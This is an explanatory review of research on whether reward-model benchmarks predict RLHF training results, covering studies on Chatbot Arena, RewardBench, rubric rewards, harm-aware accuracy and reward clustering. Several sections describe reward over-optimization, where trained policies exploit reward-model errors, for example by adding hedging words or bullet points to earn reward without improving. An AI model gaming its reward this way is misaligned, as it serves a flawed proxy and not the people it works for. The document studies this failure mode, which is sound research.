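To find out which measure predicts training results, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, the older accuracy benchmark. They used each one to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU Pro and 500 from MATH.
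2. The reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the "chosen" response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" response. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the base model on these pairs. This method raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and, unlike PPO, does not sample new responses along the way.
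4. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared responses from the nine trained policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

The training data consisted of best-of-16 winners, a selection pressure of 1.8 nats. The Arena score is a strength estimate from the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward model used | Arena score (95% interval) | Accuracy on human votes | End score |
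|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 56.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| None (base model) | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 55.7% |
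| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 52.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 57.6% |

The choice of reward model clearly mattered, though not hugely. The best and worst trained policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual Arena scale means the best would win about 56% of comparisons against the worst. Training with four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over the base model, and the votes show no measurable difference among those four policies.

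### Accuracy predicted the outcome better than best-of-K did

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, and report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Among the tests with checkable answers, AUC and pairwise accuracy predicted the score better than the best-of-K measures did, and MATH was the most informative single benchmark. The correlation between a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and people's ranking had almost no predictive value. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing language models.

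The published scores are enough to calculate such correlations and to check how much they depend on one reward model. The table shows Pearson correlations with the Arena score, with the sign reversed for the error so that a positive value always means successful prediction.

| Measure | All nine | Without Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on MATH | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on human votes | 0.71 | 0.55 |
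| AUC, mean of five benchmarks | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise accuracy, mean of five benchmarks | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Maximum score | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Error | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| End score | 0.45 | −0.01 |

With only nine policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The order of the measures is therefore uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that best-of-32 predicts training results better than accuracy does. When Athene-RM-70B, which is best on every measure in the table, is excluded, the end score does not predict training results. InternLM2-20B, for example, has the second-highest end score of the nine but produced one of the weakest policies.

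This result counts against replacing training runs with selection tests, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding faults at the top of the ranking. DPO learned from a fixed set of responses written by the base model, so the policy could not discover new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues make this point and suggest that the best-of-K measures may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimization. The selection tests and the training experiment also used different tasks. InternLM2-7B ranks programs worse than chance, yet the policy trained with it was third-best, perhaps because most of the training prompts and all the final votes came from ordinary Chatbot Arena use.

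Accuracy on human votes also has an advantage because the test votes, most training prompts and the final judgments all come from Chatbot Arena, so the same style preferences affect both the test and the final judgments. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations for human votes fell slightly and those for checkable answers did not change.

Four of the study's authors also helped build Athene, which produced the two best policies. The votes were blind, so this can't have influenced them directly, but an independent replication with other reward models would be valuable.

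### The negative correlation with RewardBench

RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prepared pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Surprisingly, across the same nine policies, a higher RewardBench score for the reward model went with a lower Arena score after training.

Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that scored well on RewardBench, so their finding doesn't show that the benchmark generally favours bad ones. Differences among top scorers are small and may come from chance or from tuning to the benchmark's particular kinds of pairs. A sample that included poor reward models might show a positive correlation. The finding does support the conclusion that developers should not use small differences at the top of RewardBench to choose a reward model for training, but the evidence comes from only nine policies, all trained from one base model with one method.

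### A reward model's weakest category

Frick and colleagues also asked how to combine results from different kinds of prompts. They calculated each measure separately for six overlapping categories of human votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs of similar responses. They then rescaled the scores in each category to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each reward model had six comparable scores on each measure.

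The paper summarized each reward model's six category scores with a quantile rather than the usual average. Quantile 0 is the model's score in its worst category, and quantile 1 is its score in its best. For almost every measure, lower quantiles predicted the Arena score better. Accuracy had its highest correlation with the Arena score, 0.80, at a low quantile.

Suppose one reward model is half a standard deviation above average in all six categories, while another is one standard deviation above average in five categories and two below in the sixth. Both average 0.5, but the second model's worst category is at −2. The finding suggests choosing the first model.

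Frick and colleagues' quantile picks out the low end of a reward model's results across categories, while the η in RETA sets the top fraction of responses to a single prompt. A reward model could do equally well in all six categories and still overrate the same rare type of response in each.

Their explanation is that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. That is plausible, but DPO on a fixed set of responses gives the model little chance to do so, so this experiment hardly tests it. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is also tiny given that there are only nine policies. The pattern recurs across measures, but all the measures use the same votes and the same nine outcomes, so they don't confirm the pattern independently.

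### Newer benchmarks and their evidence

Malik and colleagues checked *RewardBench 2* against practical use. *Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, argues that such checks are usually indirect, because they measure the selected or trained responses on unrelated datasets or with a generic judge prompt. It uses the same questions and criteria for both the benchmark and the check.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers these points and one that avoids them. A reward model should prefer the first. For meeting the user's wishes, human raters gave the first kind of response an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Their helpfulness ratings were closer, at 4.9 and 4.4, so general quality also differed a little. The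 highest reward model accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%.

The downstream test used six reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each reward model selected the best of 16 responses and, separately, served as the reward for PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's list. The table shows, as Spearman rank correlations, how well three benchmarks predicted the order of the six reward models.

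| Benchmark | With best-of-16 | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The new benchmark did better than the two older ones, but its correlations are still low. With six reward models, about a third of all random orderings would produce a correlation of at least 0.26, and about a quarter would produce one of at least 0.37. According to the paper, each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six reward models.

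The paper also reports high values, 0.92 and 0.93, on the ranking measure NDCG, but these mostly show that the benchmark identified the best reward model, InternLM2-7B, which a random guess would do one time in six. The paper's version of NDCG gives most of the credit for putting the right model first. A random order would average about 0.70, and an order with the right winner and the other five reversed would still score 0.90. The benchmark ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, although that model came second in both downstream tests.

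Best-of-16 predicted PPO results far better than any of the benchmarks did. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings differ only in that fourth and fifth places are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Fewer than 1% of random orderings would match that closely.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
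| Skywork-V2-3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The result probably differs from PPE's weak end scores because the selection test here used the same policy, questions and judge as the training test. In PPE, four language models answered checkable questions, and people then judged a fifth mostly on ordinary requests. A selection test probably predicts training best when it closely matches the training conditions, although six reward models from two families are too few to establish this.

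Using the same judge in both tests may also inflate the agreement between their results, since its mistakes could favour the same reward models each time. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs contrast a response written to satisfy the user with one written not to, so the 97.5% figure is weak evidence of how well it judges the output of a small model after PPO.

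Best-of-16 put the reward models in almost the right order, but it didn't show how badly training could go. Selecting responses with any of the six reward models improved on the untrained policy's score of about 0.136, yet PPO training on the scores of two of them, Skywork-V2-3B and InternLM2-20B, made the policy worse. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was free to move away from the kind of responses on which best-of-16 had tested the reward models.

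## Training against reward models that misjudge the best responses

Selection and training both make the reward model's top-ranked responses more likely, so in theory a best-of-n test should predict harm from training better than best-of-16 did for those six reward models.

### What a misgraded top costs in theory

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Chasing the Tail* how a reward model's errors affect the ideal policy for training with a KL penalty of strength β. Like the policy that soft best-of-n approximates, this policy weights each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The calculation relies on three assumptions.

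- The gold reward, meaning the oracle's score, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. A gold reward of 0.9 then means that a response beats 90% of the reference policy's responses, and a policy's average gold reward equals its win rate against the reference policy.
- The proxy reward is a function f of the gold reward alone.
- The function f rearranges the rewards without changing their overall distribution, so the proxy rewards are uniform too.

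The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of proxy rewards, so it is the same for every f:

KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1) − log(β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The expected gold reward does depend on f:

∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), from 0 to 1.

Here f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of responses with proxy reward u, the curve called g(u) in earlier sections. At β = 0.05, the top of the ranking has e^10 (about 22,000) times the weight of the median.

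Best-of-n averages the same curve with the weight n u^(n−1). For n = 21, this weight is close to the one for β = 0.05 near the top of the ranking, and the selection pressure is 2.1 nats, compared with 2.0 for β = 0.05. If real training and reward models met these assumptions, a best-of-n test would predict the result of training very well.

Zhang and colleagues compare a reward model that reverses the order of the best responses with one that reverses the worst. If the top fraction c is reversed, g(u) equals u up to 1 − c and 2 − c − u above it. If the bottom fraction c is reversed, g(u) equals c − u up to c and u above it. Relative to a correct ranking, reversing the top lowers the win rate e^((1−c)/β) times as much as reversing the bottom. The table gives win rates for c = 50%, and its last row shows a different error.

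| Reward model | β = 0.5 (0.15 nats) | β = 0.05 (2.0 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| Worst half reversed | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| Top half reversed | 59.7% | 55.0% |
| Worst 1% moved to the top | 64.4% | 77.9% |

At β = 0.5 the policy barely changes, so every error has a fairly small effect on the win rate. At β = 0.05, reversing the ranking of the worst half of responses has almost no effect, while reversing the top half lowers the win rate by 40 percentage points. With the top half reversed, the win rate peaks at about 63% near β = 0.22, then falls back towards 50% through over-optimization as β decreases further.

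Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a reward model that ranks the best responses accurately is good enough to guide training. They point out that a reward model can get near-optimal results at moderate KL divergence if it ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest. By their formula, reversing the order of the other 90% gives a win rate of 97.4% at β = 0.02, compared with 98.0% for a fully correct ranking.

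The reward model in the last row of the table ranks the worst 1% of responses first and all the others in the right order. Its win rate still falls to 14% at β = 0.005, or 4.3 nats. A reward model therefore also has to keep bad responses out of the top of its ranking. Mistakes among good responses do less damage. Reversing the top 10% can lower the win rate by at most 10 percentage points, because even the worst of those responses beats 90% of the others.

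The formula also assumes that f depends on gold reward alone, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This rules out random errors and preferences for length or tone. The formula still holds without this assumption if g(u) stands for the average gold reward at proxy reward u. But when errors are random, mediocre responses can reach the top of the ranking by luck, so better grading of mediocre responses helps too.

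### Rubrics that separate great responses

Zhang and colleagues then tried to build rewards that score the best responses accurately. The policy being trained rarely writes excellent responses, so they took examples from stronger language models. A reward model trained on these examples may learn the stronger models' style, whereas a rubric, or weighted checklist, rewards only the criteria it lists.

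1. GPT-4.1 read each prompt and wrote yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3.
2. GPT-4.1 compared two candidate responses and revised the rubric to tell them apart. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a longer version, this step was repeated with the two highest-scoring candidates each time, and the most varied pool came from 16 models.
3. During training, GPT-4.1 mini checked each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight.
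4. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

One medical prompt described a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two great responses named the right diagnosis, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. The revised rubric also gave credit for calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

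GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model built on the same base. HealthBench is a separate medical test that uses criteria written by experts. The last column shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses, counting ties as wrong.

| Rubrics | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
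| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The gains from the first row to the last are much larger than sampling error, which is about 1.5 percentage points for a win rate on 1,000 prompts. The evidence that great pairs work better than good ones is weaker. In the cleanest comparison, which uses one pair of each kind, the difference is 3.3 points in the general domain and 4.1 in health, but only 0.3 on a second set of general prompts.

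Accuracy on strong pairs also matches the training results only roughly. The diverse pairs gave the best policies but slightly lower accuracy than four great pairs from one model, though that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy on weaker pairs, written by the base model, also rose, from 66.2% to 69.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better accuracy at the top of the ranking was the only cause of the improvement.

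GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model for both, as in a gold reward model experiment, so that disagreement between two judges would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences, and reproducing any bias in those preferences would also raise the win rates. The HealthBench gain is better evidence of real improvement because GPT-4.1 did not write the HealthBench criteria.

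A side experiment shows why this second measure is needed. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences in the health domain. When they added responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the base model's responses in the training data, the policy's win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. They suspect the reward model had learned superficial features that impress a language-model judge.

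In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with only one pair peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained with the refined, diverse rubrics declined much later, so better rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

The theory above describes where training should end, but a policy may take a long time to get there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study how the policy changes during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyse policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a fixed list of possible responses and exact gradients.

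In the simplest version, where responses share no features, each response has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. The logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its proxy reward and V the policy's current average proxy reward. A response gains ground only if it scores above average, and a common response moves much faster than a rare one. Shang and colleagues derive three classes of reward error from this.

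- Harmful errors include the familiar one, a bad response that scores above the best response. A bad response with a middling score can also do harm if it is common, because the policy may settle on it for a long time.
- Harmless errors include a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average, unless the response is actually the best one. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect.
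- Helpful errors give a low score to a common but mediocre response. This stops the policy from settling on it and leaves more room for the best response to grow.

Surprisingly, a reward error can help training. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%, respectively. The average reward is −0.62, so the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average drops to −0.98. The best response's logit then grows at 0.020, and the logits of all other responses fall.

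This same error would count against the reward model in a best-of-n test. With correct scores, the best of four responses has a mean gold reward of 0.11. When the mediocre response is marked down to −1, its score no longer separates it from the bad ones, and the mean falls to −0.57. Selection is limited to responses that the reference policy already writes, so choosing a mediocre response over a bad one is an improvement. In training, the same preference can keep the policy stuck on mediocre responses.

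The theorem behind this result shows that the delay caused by the mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. Let p be the best response's initial probability. With correct rewards, the time to escape the mediocre response grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), while with the helpful error, the time to reach the best response grows no faster than 1/p. But the guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly. Making the best response a million times rarer multiplies it by only about 3.

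The result about rare responses also covers a rare fault only if training stops soon enough. It guarantees that a wrong score has little effect up to a training time T if the initial probability of the affected responses is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with T. With features of length 1, rewards that are wrong by 2 and an allowed change of 1%, the bound is about one in two million at T = 1 and one in 50 billion at T = 2.

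### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not count a wrong ranking when the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because such a response is unlikely to gain probability. The measure depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each language model a developer wants to train.

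To test it, they trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM, a reward model left out of the 13, served as the oracle. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in oracle score better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

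But none of these measures predicted training well. Every rank correlation with the gain was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses, and that rankings alone give too little information about how much better one response is than another.

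A simpler experiment supports their account of mediocre responses. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, half credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Even then, the model sometimes learned both quickly with half credit. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

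### Different scores for equally good responses

Both theories so far treat an error as a wrong score for a good, mediocre or bad response. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine a different fault. They call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses.

In one of their examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both answers are right. The reward model Skywork V1 scores them −1.3 and −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win that year, gets −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

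Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses of unequal quality scores higher. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. Both measures treat scores as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance, here 10% of the spread of scores for the prompt. They tested reward models on a part of RewardBench 2 in which many questions have several correct answers. Scores labeled "clustered" come from a remedy described below.

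| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four reward models almost always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, yet they treat most pairs of equally good answers as different. A best-of-n test can't detect this fault. If eight responses are equally good, the oracle's score is the same whichever one the reward model picks.

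Unlike best-of-n selection, training applies a reward model's preferences repeatedly. GRPO and PPO reward each response for scoring above a baseline, so an irrelevant feature that earns slightly higher scores becomes more common with every update. Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this with reward models trained mostly on pairs in which the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". When the hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy first learned the task, then hedged more and more until it followed instructions less well. The decline was milder at 10%.

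The proposed remedy, reward clustering, groups responses whose scores are probably equivalent and gives each group a whole-number reward. It estimates the uncertainty of a score by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. Clustering slowed training by about 15%. In the hedging experiment, it allowed a little hedging but preserved task performance.

Clustering helped less consistently with ordinary reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models above at two strengths of KL penalty, then evaluated it on three tests of mathematics and instruction following. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and, by their count, made none significantly worse. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with only three runs per setting. With Skywork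 V2, one average score on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The same failure occurred without clustering.

Training on ArmoRM's raw scores lowered the MATH result from 47.2 before training to averages of 19.1 and 20.8 at the two penalties. This is a reason to be cautious about the harm-aware results, because Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as their oracle. However, they found similar trends when they replaced it with either another reward model or a GPT judge.

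### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest conflict between benchmark accuracy and training results. It studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on the human votes of PPE.

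Each judge then served as the reward model for training the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and conversation kept improving for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B but fell sharply for the one trained with RRM-32B. So a fault can appear in training without showing up in pairwise accuracy, but nobody compared the two judges under best-of-n.

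Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons, using Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons for each correct verdict against a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might choose the kinder of two replies because it uses bullet points. The verdict is right for that pair, but a policy trained against this judge can earn reward by adding bullet points without being kinder.

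They therefore propose counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons are right too. Across seven reward models, this fidelity score had a much higher correlation with training results than plain accuracy did. But much of that difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. Readers can repeat the calculation without it, using the published scores for the other six.

| Correlation with training results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
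|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, all seven | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. The six remaining models are all versions of Qwen3 in two sizes, so they are hardly independent. One of them also doesn't fit the explanation well. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give more correct verdicts without checking its reasons, its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. When they also rewarded correct reasons, the policy scored 61.7.

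Training also changes abilities in ways that a benchmark of preferred and rejected replies would not predict. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's score on the conversation test WildBench rose from 72.8 to 83.7, but its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell from 67.6 to 64.1. By contrast, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, found that RLHF improved reasoning far beyond its effect on preferences. They trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with RLHF before separate training on mathematics and programming, and attribute the improvement partly to less wordy responses.

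### Why a fixed pool misses what training finds

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while training also uses the differences between them. Suppose two responses are equally common and their scores differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. If another reward model multiplies every score by 3, that rises to 99.8%, although best-of-n selects the same responses with both models.

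This may have contributed to the result in the first section, where reward models performed equally well under best-of-n but differently under PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* examines reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. It proves that pairwise comparisons can't determine the scale of such a model, because multiplying every average and spread by the same number doesn't change the predicted preferences. The paper sets the scale with extra labels that show whether a response passes a low and a high quality threshold.

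The larger problem is that training moves the policy to responses the reference pool never contained, and rescaling the scores can't solve it. The hedging experiment suggests a simple model of how this happens. Suppose the number of hedging words in a response follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The reward model adds a fixed bonus for each hedging word. The oracle applies no penalty for up to five but a sharp one for more.

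In a best-of-64 test that always picks the most hedged response, the pick has about four hedging words on average and more than five in only 3.7% of cases, so the oracle finds almost nothing wrong. The ideal trained policy multiplies the probability of a response with k hedging words by a factor proportional to e^(k × bonus/β), which raises the mean of the Poisson distribution from 1 to e^(bonus/β). If the bonus is 2.3 times β, the mean is 10, and 93% of responses have more than five hedging words. The reference policy writes ten or more hedging words in only about one in nine million responses.

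Training can reach such a response gradually rather than by luck. Responses with two or three hedging words score above average, so they become common, and the policy then starts to produce some with four or five. Each step needs only responses that the current policy already produces. In the more general version of Shang and colleagues' formula, responses with similar features also raise one another's probability, which makes these steps easier. A fault that is rare under the reference policy can therefore become common if a series of ordinary responses leads to it, each scoring a little higher than the last.

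Best-of-n involves no such chain, which may explain a pattern Malik and colleagues reported for *RewardBench 2*. According to Lai and colleagues, the benchmark's scores closely tracked best-of-n results but often failed to predict the policy that RLHF produced.

Regularly updating the reward model with fresh human feedback limits this problem, but Zhang and colleagues describe such updates as costly and slow. A tester can also update the selection test during training by drawing a new pool of responses from the partly trained policy and having the oracle score it. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4 labels, five such pools of 25,600 responses would cost about $1,000. These tests can show when the reward model stops being reliable for the policy, but only after training has begun.
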